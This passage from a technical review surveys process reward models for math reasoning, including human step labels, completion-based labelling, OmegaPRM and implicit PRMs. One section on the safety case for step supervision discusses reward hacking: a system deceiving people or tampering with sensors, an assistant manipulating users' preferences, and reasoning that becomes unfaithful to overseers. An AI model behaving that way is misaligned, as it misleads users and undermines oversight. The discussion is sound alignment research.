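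When each model chose among 500 solutions, the one trained on step labels did best at every training set size. This is the study's best evidence that step labels help, because all the models trained on the same solutions. The large PRM's whole-solution verdicts also worked better as training labels than answer matching did, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to false positives in answer matching. They think MATH may exaggerate that problem, so they consider the whole-solution verdicts the more relevant baseline. The experiment assumes that the large PRM is a fair substitute for human labellers, but its mistakes may be more regular than theirs and so easier for a smaller model to learn.

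The same curves may help explain why Uesato and colleagues found that step and outcome supervision tied on GSM8K. In the curves, a little step supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and step labels did better when both had the same amount of data. Uesato and colleagues had step labels on 1,560 solutions, while their ORM could learn from 96 solutions to each of 7,118 problems, or about 680,000. Lightman and colleagues believe this difference in scale explains the tie. The curves come only from MATH, however, so scale may not be the whole explanation. On easier problems, where an ORM already judges most steps correctly, more step labels might have made little difference.

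### Choosing which solutions to label

Showing labellers the solutions that would improve the model most is a form of active learning, in which the current model helps choose its next training examples. Lightman and colleagues could not afford to test their selection method with human labellers, so they used the large PRM to label the selected solutions instead. To select them, they trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more for each problem. In each training set, 80% of the solutions were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and the other 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest, whether their answers were right or wrong.

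They estimated from the slopes of the fitted lines that this selection was 2.6 times as data-efficient as random sampling, so about 100 selected solutions would be as useful as 260 random ones. The largest selected set fell slightly below the trend, possibly because it used 200 of the 1,000 available solutions per problem, which limited its variety. They also tried retraining the selecting PRM between rounds, as they had during the human labelling, but this was unstable and the resulting models were no better. The 2.6-fold estimate therefore supports choosing convincing wrong answers, but not the repeated retraining that was also used to collect PRM800K.

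In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) chose which solutions to label by the PRM's own uncertainty instead of the wrong-answer rule. They gave one PRM up to 32 output layers, each predicting the probability that a step is correct. They sent a solution for labelling if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the average prediction was too far from both 0 and 1 or the output layers disagreed too much. The best setting counted a step as uncertain if the average was between 0.05 and 0.95 or the standard deviation across the layers was above 0.005. They trained the PRM only on the solutions selected this way.

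With only half of a pool of 100,000 solutions labelled, this PRM matched one trained on the full pool. Both had an F1 score of about 0.67 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step. At the halfway point, it scored 3.3 points higher than a PRM trained on a random selection. The selection method needs no answer key, so it is easier to apply outside mathematics than the wrong-answer rule. But the labels came from a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, rather than from people. The experiment therefore showed a saving in computation and did not test whether the method would make the best use of a human expert's time.

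### Label errors and later use

Researchers still compare other sources of labels with PRM800K. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on human labels from PRM800K, on labels from a language model acting as a judge, and on labels from sampled completions. The human labels gave the best F1 score on ProcessBench with the fewest training samples. They did best even on olympiad-level problems, although every human-labelled solution was to a MATH problem. But the model trained on them was less accurate than majority voting when selecting solutions from an already strong policy. With eight solutions per problem, it averaged 64.9% over seven test sets, compared with 66.2% for majority voting.

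People's labels contain mistakes too, and it is not clear how many. To join the PRM800K project, labellers had to meet the 75% screening threshold on 30 test questions. Many may have scored well above it, and it does not measure the error rate of the finished dataset. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) therefore reads too much into the threshold when it infers that up to a quarter of the dataset's labels may be wrong. Researchers still treat these labels as correct when they evaluate other labels, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* used them in 2026 to measure the accuracy of automatic labels.

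Labelling errors affect some kinds of PRM more than others. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested this by randomly flipping some of PRM800K's step labels, varying both the share of solutions affected and the chance of flipping each label in them. PRMs that output a score directly, like those of Lightman and colleagues, were highly sensitive to the errors, while PRMs that first write out an assessment of the solution were robust to them. The paper also notes that labelling long solutions costs more in law and medicine than in mathematics, because specialists have to read them.

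People with enough expertise can label an agent's actions consistently. For *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test set of runs by tool-using agents, two experts independently labelled every step. They agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767, and settled the rest by discussion. Three language models that the researchers used for reference agreed with the final labels on only 67 to 72% of steps. However, having two experts label every step and discuss disagreements is far more practical for a test set than for training data on the scale of PRM800K.

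### The safety case for supervising steps

Another reason to want step labels, besides better selection, came from Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought (2022), which was working on AI for tasks such as literature review. They argued that developers should supervise the process AI systems use instead of the results. People already trust some plans this way. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, even though they had not seen many similar telescopes succeed.

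Their argument was partly about usefulness, since decades-long forecasts, policy decisions and AI safety research provide few outcomes to train on, or provide them too late. It was also about safety, since a sufficiently capable system might hack its reward by deceiving people or tampering with the sensors. A system has less to gain from gaming the final result if people understand what each of its parts does and approve the parts on that basis.

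Uesato and colleagues give a more specific version of this argument. An assistant trained to maximise its users' overall satisfaction could earn more reward by nudging them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If users instead rate each action when it happens, the assistant might still change their later preferences, but training would not reward it for doing so. *Thoughts on process based supervision*, an essay on the same proposal, mentions a newer name for it, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA).

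By this reasoning, a label based on value or progress is still outcome supervision, even though it is attached to a step, because it rewards the step for leading to the right answer. Human judgments of correctness are closer to what Stuhlmüller and Byun proposed, although PRM800K's labellers knew the final answers and may sometimes have relied on them. Uesato and colleagues point out more generally that a person who rates a step may be judging the reasoning or deferring to its result.

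Ought also expected commercial and scientific pressure in the other direction, because training a whole system on one metric almost always improves that metric, even as it makes the system's parts harder to understand. Lightman and colleagues therefore emphasised the alignment tax, which is the performance that developers give up by choosing a safer method. They wrote that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, since their PRM also selected more correct answers. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), adds the qualification "at least in the math domain".

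The evidence for a negative tax is narrow. Lightman and colleagues showed that a PRM was better at choosing among solutions from a fixed policy, but the safety argument is mostly about what a policy learns when it trains on the scores. Uesato and colleagues trained policies and found no clear difference between using a PRM and an ORM. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warn that directly rewarding a model's visible reasoning might make that reasoning a less faithful guide for human overseers to how the model reaches its decisions.

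Lightman and colleagues said they did not know how far their results would extend beyond mathematics, and Uesato and colleagues gave a reason to expect a difference. In mathematics, bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers also encourages sound steps. In other domains, bad conduct can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates a user into reporting more satisfaction. Supervising steps would do more for safety there, but the alignment tax could be positive, because the policy would lose a shortcut that raised its measured performance.

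## Labelling steps by completing them many times

A program can label the steps of a solution without checking the mathematics if it has the correct final answer and a model that can complete partial solutions. If completions of a partial solution often reach the right answer, the partial solution probably contains no serious mistake. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Math-Shepherd*, first released in 2023, to label about 440,000 solutions without human annotators. Many later datasets copied the method, although its labels proved much noisier than the first tests suggested.

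### Turning completions into labels

To label step i, the method cuts the solution after that step and gives everything up to the cut to a completer, a language model that writes the rest. The completer samples N completions, and a program compares their final answers a_1 to a_N with the known answer a*. Wang and colleagues defined two ways to turn the comparisons into a label:

$$y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*)$$

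Soft estimation labels a step with the share of its completions that succeed, which estimates the step's value under the completer. Hard estimation records only whether at least one completion succeeds.

Their example concerns a polynomial p of degree 4 whose leading coefficient is 1 and whose roots include 1, 2 and 3. The task is to find p(0) + p(4). One solution starts with p(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − r), where r is the unknown fourth root. This is a good start, because p(0) = 6r and p(4) = 24 − 6r, so the sum is 24 whatever r is. But a later mistake leads to the answer 20, so the solution's outcome label is 0. Three completions from the first step end in 24, 24 and 20. The step's soft label is therefore 2/3 and its hard label is 1, and the later mistake affects neither.

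To build the dataset, Wang and colleagues trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the GSM8K and MATH training sets and sampled 15 solutions per problem from each. Removing duplicates left about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. They used Llemma-7B, an open model for mathematics, as the completer, with N = 8. They trained their PRM on the hard labels, mainly because two-valued labels fit an ordinary language-model training pipeline, and found that soft labels made no substantial difference.

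### Selection and training results

For each test problem, a policy generated 256 solutions, and each method chose an answer. The PRM scored a solution by its lowest step score.

| Policy and test set | Majority vote | ORM | PRM | Vote weighted by PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B, GSM8K | 88.0% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Llemma-34B, GSM8K | 82.6% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-67B, GSM8K | 88.2% | 92.6% | 93.3% | 92.5% |
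| LLaMA2-70B, MATH-500 | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% | 45.2% |
| Llemma-34B, MATH-500 | 44.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-67B, MATH-500 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% | 48.1% |

The PRM beat the ORM by about one point on GSM8K and by two to four points on MATH-500. Both models were trained on data from the same sampled solutions, so this comparison isolates the effect of the labels better than the main experiment by Lightman and colleagues did. On a Hungarian school-leaving exam of 33 questions, the solutions chosen by the PRM earned 63 points out of 100, and those chosen by the ORM earned 54.

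The PRM also selected better MATH-500 answers than one trained on PRM800K, but this does not show that the automatic labels were more accurate. Wang and colleagues point out that their dataset was four times as large and that GPT-4 wrote the PRM800K solutions, which differ from those of the open models tested.

They then used the PRM to train policies with a step-by-step version of PPO, which gives a reward at the last token of every step instead of only at the end of the solution. The table shows the accuracy of a single answer. "Own correct solutions" means the policy was trained further to imitate its own sampled solutions that reached the right answer.

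| Training | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 66.6% | 19.2% | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Own correct solutions | 68.5% | 19.9% | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| PPO with ORM | 70.8% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| Step-by-step PPO with PRM | 73.2% | 21.6% | 84.1% | 33.0% |

More than half of the gain on each test came from PPO with outcome scores, and step scores added between 0.8 and 2.4 points. The outcome scores came from a learned ORM, although a program could have checked the model's answers directly against the known ones. The experiment did not test whether step scores would have beaten a reward based on that check, which is simpler and more reliable.

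Training the policy with PPO also made the PRM less useful for selecting answers. Before PPO, using the PRM to choose among Mistral-7B's answers gave 37.3% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. After PPO, the PRM gave 41.1% and majority voting gave 42.3%. Wang and colleagues think the original PRM was no longer good enough to judge the improved policy.

### The 86% accuracy figure

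Wang and colleagues checked their labels by marking 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With LLaMA2-70B as the completer and N = 4, hard labels matched the human ones 86% of the time. A 13-billion-parameter completer reached 85%, about ten points above the best older method, which compared each step with a reference solution.

This figure is of little use for judging the dataset itself, which used a 7-billion-parameter completer and N = 8 and drew most of its solutions from the harder MATH problems. The completers also did better when their training data included the questions they were completing.

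Accuracy fell as N grew beyond 4, because hard estimation gives a wrong step more chances to be labelled 1. If a completer recovers from a certain wrong step 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of N completions succeeds is 1 − 0.95^N, which is 19% for N = 4, 34% for N = 8 and 96% for N = 64. With enough completions, almost any step gets a 1. Too few completions cause the opposite error. If a correct step on a hard problem also had a 5% success rate, it would wrongly get a 0 about two times in three with N = 8. Soft labels don't have this problem, and they moved closer to the human labels as N rose.

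### Reducing the cost with binary search

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCAN* that labelling every step of a ten-step solution with N = 8 takes 80 completions. At that rate, 440,000 solutions would need about 35 million completions. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the number of completions by looking only for the first error. Their algorithm, OmegaPRM, finds it with the binary search described earlier, so the number of completions for a solution with M steps grows with log M instead of M.

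In their illustration, the algorithm first cuts a wrong solution after step 4. A quarter of the completions from there succeed, so it looks for the error in later steps. Half succeed after step 6 and none after step 7, so it labels step 7 as the first error. With eight completions per test, the three tests take 24 completions.

The completions from each test are also new solutions, many with mistakes of their own. OmegaPRM stores them, so each problem grows a tree of partial solutions, and later searches start from a stored completion. To choose which completion r of a partial solution s to search next, it uses the score

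$$Q(s, r) = \alpha^{\,1-\text{MC}(s)} \cdot \beta^{\,\text{len}(r)/L}$$

where MC(s) is the share of completions from s that succeed, len(r) is the completion's length in tokens, and the constants are α = 0.5, β = 0.9 and L = 500. A 500-token completion scores 0.84 if 90% of the completions from s succeed, but only 0.48 if 10% do. An extra term favours partial solutions that the search has seldom visited. The aim is to find wrong completions of partial solutions that usually succeed, much as Lightman and colleagues showed their labellers convincing wrong answers.

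With the same computing budget, labelling every step produced 200,000 labels and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, or 75 times as many. Labels from the same tree share much of their text, so the 15 million presumably carry less than 75 times as much information. Luo and colleagues trained on a random tenth of them.

Google's Gemini Pro scored 51% on MATH-500 with a single answer and 69.4% with a vote over 64 solutions weighted by a PRM trained on OmegaPRM's labels. An unweighted majority vote already reached 67.2%, so the PRM added only 2.2 points. A PRM trained on PRM800K's labels gave 67.6%. For the open Gemma 2 27B, the majority vote scored 54.7%, the vote weighted by the OmegaPRM-trained PRM 58.2%, and the vote weighted by the PRM800K-trained one 57.2%.

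Other methods shorten the search further. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* found in 22,000 wrong solutions that a problem's difficulty strongly predicts where the first error falls, so it uses difficulty to choose where the search starts. *SAPO* (2026) predicts the first error and uses completions only to check that prediction. With a small completer, this took between a third and half of the time and computation needed to label every step. It also used less computation than OmegaPRM's search.

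Binary search is more fragile than testing every step, because one wrong test sends it to the wrong half of the solution. If the first half is correct but the completer reaches the right answer from it only 10% of the time, all eight completions fail in 43% of cases, and the search then looks for an error in the correct half. To limit this, Luo and colleagues ran 32 attempts at each training problem and dropped the problems that the model always or never solved.

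### Excused mistakes and rejected good steps

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* gives an example of each kind of label error. One problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. A solution correctly finds the factors 3, 7 and 481, then treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. A completer that corrects this error can still reach the right answer, 40, which makes the false step look correct. A PRM trained on ordinary completion labels scored that step 89 out of 100. In a base-3 subtraction problem, the same PRM gave a score of 40 to a step that correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23.

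The paper also compared hard labels with the human labels on a test portion of PRM800K, using seven completers of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Agreement ranged from 61% to 67%, far below the 86% on grade-school problems. Larger completers did no better. The 32-billion-parameter model agreed with people on 63% of steps, compared with 67% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics.

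Ding and colleagues explain why a stronger completer rejects fewer correct steps but accepts more incorrect ones. They had four completers label 3,400 solutions from ProcessBench, in which people had already marked the first error. A completer placed the error too early mostly on problems it seldom solved, because it could not reach the right answer even from correct steps. Completers also placed errors too late, because they repaired the first mistake and failed only after more had built up. For the stronger Qwen model, these late labels were concentrated on problems it usually solved.

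Ding and colleagues try to remove the completer's influence on the labels by dividing its success rate from a step by its success rate on the whole problem and capping the result at 1. If a completer solves a problem 40% of the time and succeeds from a step 30% of the time, the step's label is 0.75. They use these adjusted labels only for steps close to the detected error, where mistakes in locating it are most likely, and hard labels for earlier steps. They also use fewer completions by labelling only wrong solutions to problems the completer usually solves, and accepting solutions to those problems that reach the correct answer as they are.

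A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on 197,000 samples labelled this way reached an average F1 score of 0.591 on ProcessBench, compared with 0.565 for the same model trained on PRM800K. The gain came mainly from grade-school problems, where the scores were 0.809 and 0.682. On one of the two olympiad-level sets, the model trained on PRM800K's human labels did better, by 0.507 to 0.459, and on the other the two models were level.

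*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* combines two corrections to the labels. The first is the filter described earlier for completions that repair the tested step, which raised agreement with human labels to between 67% and 71%. In the second, the PRM rescores its own training steps, and its score replaces any label that differs from it by more than a set amount. Average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 0.304 to 0.443 with the first correction and to 0.574 with the second. The paper justifies the second correction by saying that few wrong labels remain after the filter, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that about three in ten still disagreed with human labels. The large gain suggests that when the PRM strongly disagreed with a label, it was right more often than wrong.

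*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from a theoretical model. Among the steps that hard estimation marks as correct, those with the fewest successful completions have the least reliable labels. In experiments at Alibaba, however, requiring more than one success to mark a step correct made PRMs worse.

### Completions, judges and people compared

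Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team ran those experiments as part of the most thorough test of completion labels. They first applied the method from *Math-Shepherd* on a larger scale, with about 500,000 problems, six to eight solutions to each and eight completions per step. The resulting PRMs did worse than majority voting when choosing among eight solutions. They were also much worse at finding errors than a PRM trained on the smaller PRM800K dataset.

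To find out why, the researchers ran the comparison of human, judge and completion labels introduced in the previous section. They told the judge, a general-purpose language model called Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to check each paragraph in turn and stop at the first error. It did not see the answer key. Best-of-8 accuracy is an average over seven test sets, on which majority voting scored 66.2%. The F1 columns are for ProcessBench.

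| Source of labels | Samples | Best-of-8 | F1, average | F1, GSM8K | F1, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, from Wang and colleagues | 440,000 | 64.3% | 0.289 | 0.625 | 0.137 |
| Completions, new data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 0.401 | 0.740 | 0.194 |
| Judge, same new data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 0.465 | 0.609 | 0.394 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 0.565 | 0.682 | 0.507 |

The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because both use labels for the same solutions. The PRM trained on completion labels did better than the one trained on the judge's labels on grade-school problems, but far worse on olympiad problems. On the olympiad problems, it accepted only 41% of the fully correct solutions, while the other PRM accepted 97%. We would expect this if completers often fail to finish correct work on hard problems, so that the PRM learns to reject it.

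Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic sources. They kept a solution only if the completion labels and the judge's labels agreed on where its first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 samples passed this filter. A PRM trained on them found errors much better than one trained on all the completion labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. So for finding errors, adding completions to a judge mostly reduced the training data needed.

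Hard and soft labels performed about equally on 3 million unfiltered samples, but hard labels were substantially better on the 1.5 million that passed the filter. Zhang and colleagues argue that a step is either correct or not, so a label of 0.6 on a correct step blurs the distinction. Eight completions also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Zhang and colleagues tried counting a step as correct only when its success rate exceeded a threshold, from 1/8 up to 7/8, and performance fell as the threshold rose. A single success is weak evidence that a step is correct, but a stricter rule presumably rejects too many good steps on hard problems.

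Other teams prefer soft labels. In a small test by Luo and colleagues, a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. *MM-PRM* (2025), which applies OmegaPRM to problems with images, argues that soft labels are useful because a success rate reflects the problem's difficulty and the completer's uncertainty as well as the step's correctness. Zhang and colleagues object to soft labels for much the same reason, that they reflect more than the step's correctness. The disagreement is partly about the PRM's purpose, because difficulty and uncertainty are relevant to forecasting success but add noise when the PRM is used to check a step.

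### Why best-of-N can hide a weak PRM

In the table above, the new completion labels gave the best selection accuracy but a poor F1 score, while human labels did the reverse. Zhang and colleagues blame best-of-N evaluation, which counts a solution as correct if its final answer is right, even when its steps are wrong. They hand-checked solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct that reached the right answer and found that many contained faulty steps, with a larger share on harder problems. A PRM that correctly marks such solutions down may lose accuracy in a best-of-N test.

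ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. On the 94 from MATH, a PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data found the error in 9.6%, and one trained on PRM800K found it in 50%. Four open PRMs gave the last step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually states the answer, so these models were largely scoring the answer, as an ORM does.

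The best way to combine step scores also depends on the labels. Multiplying them makes sense if each is the probability that one step is correct. Scores trained on completions instead predict the final result, so each already reflects the steps before it. If a correct solution's scores are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, their product is only 0.19, although the last score correctly predicts success. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score alone worked best for PRMs trained on completions, while the product or the minimum worked better for those trained on human or judge labels. Their main tables use the product for all the PRMs, which puts completion labels at a disadvantage in the best-of-8 column.

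Their critique matters most to developers who want a PRM to check reasoning. If they only need correct answers from a fixed policy, best-of-N measures the relevant result, and a PRM that behaves like an ORM may be good enough.

The team's final PRMs, trained on the 1.5 million filtered samples with hard labels, reached F1 scores on ProcessBench of 0.735 for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.783 for the 72-billion-parameter version. When choosing among eight solutions from a 7-billion-parameter policy, they scored 67.6% and 69.3%, both above majority voting. But a 72-billion-parameter ORM trained without step labels scored 68.9% on the same task, and it narrowly beat the larger PRM on solutions from a 72-billion-parameter policy, by 70.8% to 70.7%. The models clearly learned to find errors from the filtered labels, but this gave the larger PRM almost no advantage over the ORM in choosing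 answers.

### What the method still requires

Completion labelling needs no human step labels, but it does need an answer key. Luo and colleagues list this as a limitation, since the program cannot check which completions succeed without known answers, and they say the method would need adapting for open-ended tasks. The answers must also be hard to guess. Half of the 10,000 training problems in *MM-PRM* are multiple-choice. If a question has four options, eight random guesses include the right one 90% of the time, so almost any step would be marked correct under hard estimation. The soft labels used in *MM-PRM* reduce this problem, though guessing still raises the success rate after a bad step.

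The method also needs a completer that can solve the problem at least occasionally. If it never succeeds, every step gets a 0, including the correct ones, so the completions cannot supply useful step labels even when the answer is known. Luo and colleagues discarded such problems for this reason. GRPO with outcome rewards also provides no training signal on these problems. A person or a capable judge could still label the correct opening steps of a failed solution.

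## Getting step rewards without step labels or answer keys

Completion labelling requires dozens of checks against the answer key per solution. Another approach checks each finished solution only once and works out step scores from those results. Other methods use no answer key and instead use a language model to judge the steps, and one trains a PRM only on probabilities that a language model already assigns.

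### Copying the outcome to every step

The simplest way to get step labels is to give every step the solution's outcome label, but this marks the correct steps of a failed solution as wrong.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FreePRM*, train on these copied labels but let the model abstain. For each step, it predicts three probabilities that add up to 1: right, wrong and "buffer". On a step from a failed solution, the loss is

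$$-\log\big(p^{\text{wrong}} + b\,p^{\text{buffer}}\big)$$

where b is randomly 1 or 0, and is 1 with probability p^buffer. Suppose the model gives a correct line in a failed solution 0.2 for wrong, 0.5 for buffer and 0.3 for right. The loss is 0.36 if the buffer counts and 1.61 if it does not, so the model can reduce its loss by being unsure, without calling a good line bad. If the buffer always counted, the model could put everything there and learn nothing, which is why b is random. The last step has no buffer and gets extra weight, because its correctness follows the outcome closely.

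Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the Math-Shepherd solutions without the dataset's step labels. Its average F1 score on ProcessBench was 0.530, between the 0.289 of a PRM trained on those labels and the 0.565 of one trained on PRM800K. With a fifth of the data, copied labels alone gave 0.285 and adding the random buffer raised this to 0.343. Most of the improvement came from also tripling the weight of the last step, which raised the score to 0.491. But doubling the data to two fifths lowered it to 0.417, so small differences between this method and others mean little.

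*AutoPSV* (2024) trains a verifier on outcomes, measures the verifier's confidence after each step, and marks the first error at the step where confidence falls by more than a set proportion.

### A step score from two language models

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, also train on outcomes alone, but get their step scores from the form of the reward model. Their implicit PRM consists of a fixed reference model and a copy of it that they train. The score of a whole solution y is

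$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where the two probabilities are those that the trained model and the reference model assign to the solution, and β is a scaling constant, 0.05 in their experiments. A positive score means that training made the solution more likely. One way to train the model is to convert r(y) into a probability of correctness and apply the usual cross-entropy loss with the outcome label. Another is direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of solutions and raises the score of the correct one relative to the wrong one.

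A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the parts. The log-ratio is therefore a sum, and the sum can stop after any step t:

$$q_t = \beta \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})}$$

Here y_i is the i-th step and y_{<i} is everything before it, including the problem. The reward for step t is q_t − q_{t−1}, which is the log-ratio for that step alone. If the reference model gives the line 5x = 6x − 7 a probability of 0.10 and the trained model gives it 0.02 (invented figures), the line's reward is 0.05 × log 0.2, or about −0.08.

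The partial sum q_t acts as a value because of a cancellation. Let the reference model finish the partial solution in every possible way, writing z for the rest of the solution, and average the exponentiated final scores:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big] = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})} \sum_{z} \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid y_{\le t})\, \frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid y_{\le t})} = e^{q_t/\beta}$$

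Inside the sum, the reference probabilities cancel, and the trained model's probabilities for all continuations add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]$$

So q_t is a kind of average of the final scores the reference model would reach from this point, and we can compute it without generating any completions. The exponential gives extra weight to the highest-scoring completions. As β grows, q_t approaches the ordinary average, like soft estimation, and as β shrinks, it approaches the maximum, like hard estimation. Yuan and colleagues argue that a value between the two is more accurate, because soft estimation tends to be too low and hard estimation too high.

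The identity holds for any two language models, even an untrained one and its copy, so it shows only that the partial sums agree with the model's own final scores, not that those scores are right. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) similarly objects that training constrains only the total for a whole solution, yet reinforcement learning then uses the parts of that total as if each had been learned. Two models could fit the same outcome labels equally well but divide the totals differently among the steps. The partial sum also starts at zero for every problem, so it compares a partial solution with the reference model's usual chances of success on that problem and cannot show that the problem is hard.

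Yuan and colleagues trained reward models on 33,000 mathematics problems, with eight solutions to each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, marked against known answers. They used the models' scores to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to MATH-500 problems from three policies. Of the four training objectives they tried, DPO gave an average accuracy of 50.4%, cross-entropy 48.4% and KTO 45.7%. Their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd on the same solutions reached 47.8% and took 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version, counting both data collection and training. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels in a second round of training brought no improvement, though they warn that those labels were noisy and that a better algorithm might be able to use them.

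The Llama model had some of this ability to select answers before any reward training. Scoring answers by the model's own probabilities gave 45.8% accuracy, compared with an average of 39.1% for a single answer. Training on outcomes therefore added at most four to five points.

Finding errors is harder for an implicit PRM than choosing among solutions. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, EurusPRM, an openly released implicit PRM, had an F1 score of only about 0.31 on ProcessBench. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites a theoretical reason to expect this: spreading one outcome over many tokens gives a noisy signal, so implicit rewards can fit the training data well and still generalise poorly. An implicit PRM can help choose among solutions without step labels, but there is little evidence that it can check their steps.

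The method has an advantage outside mathematics because DPO requires only a judgment of which of two responses is better, and a person can often make that judgment when no answer key exists. *MT-RewardTree* (2025), for example, derives token-level rewards for machine translation from preferences between translations.

### Updating the scores during training

A fixed PRM becomes less accurate as the policy changes, as Wang and colleagues found after PPO. An implicit PRM is easy to keep current because updating it on new solutions requires only the right-or-wrong marks that reinforcement learning already collects. Cui and colleagues built PRIME (2025) on this idea. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME updates the implicit PRM with the cross-entropy loss on the same marked responses that train the policy.

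Each token's advantage then combines the implicit rewards from that point on with the outcome reward. The baseline is the mean reward of the other responses in the group, and the advantage is not divided by the standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct, the outcome part is 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, for a correct response and −2/7, or about −0.29, for a wrong one. The implicit rewards make the advantage differ from token to token.

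*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) reports that PRIME raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's average score on six benchmarks from 23.3 to 36.0. That gain is measured from the starting policy, so it includes whatever outcome rewards alone would have achieved. The same paper points out that the quality of PRIME's token scores is limited by that of a reward model that is still learning during the run. It argues for taking the scores from a PRM already trained to judge steps, which brings back the need for step labels or a substitute.

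### What theory says about outcome labels

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes needs not many more examples than learning from step rewards. They study offline learning, in which the learner has a fixed set of recorded solutions and sees either a reward for each step or only the total. Their method searches a given class of step-reward functions for the one whose totals best match the recorded totals. It then passes that function's step rewards to any standard offline algorithm. For a policy π, the fitted function's error in estimating the expected total reward is, up to a constant, at most

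$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded solutions, |R| is the number of functions in the class, and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which π is more likely than the policy that produced the data to reach a given state and take a given action there.

Surprisingly, C compares single steps rather than whole solutions, which would give a far larger factor. If π is twice as likely to make each of ten independent choices, it is 1,024 times as likely to make all ten.

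Comparing single steps is enough because errors in the fitted rewards show up in the totals of recorded solutions unless they also cancel for a new policy. Suppose the function overrates an early step by 0.3 and underrates a later one by 0.3, so one solution's total is right. If many recorded solutions reach the same state between those steps by different routes, the later error affects them all. Their totals can all be right only if every common route has the same early error, and in that case the errors also cancel for a new policy.

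This argument holds only if different solutions can reach the same state. When a language model writes text, the state is everything written so far, so two solutions can't reach the same state once they differ. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis of DPO that step-level coverage then essentially becomes coverage of whole solutions. The exponential saving therefore disappears in the setting where people train PRMs.

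Unlike correctness labels, their step rewards also add up to the outcome by definition. A label that locates the first error gives information that the theorem does not cover. The theorem also does not guarantee that the fitted rewards will identify the faulty step, since it bounds only the error in a policy's expected total. It therefore gives limited support to their suggestion that any practical advantage of process supervision comes from shortcomings in current algorithms.

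The proof covers only data collected in advance, whereas methods like GRPO train on new solutions from the changing policy. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied that case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. They give an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes when the possible policies do not differ too much in the states and actions they reach. They also construct a two-step problem with a d-dimensional reward function, where the number of samples needed grows roughly with d² if the learner sees step rewards but exponentially with d if it sees only outcomes. Step rewards can thus be essential for some problems, but neither paper establishes whether mathematical reasoning is one of them.

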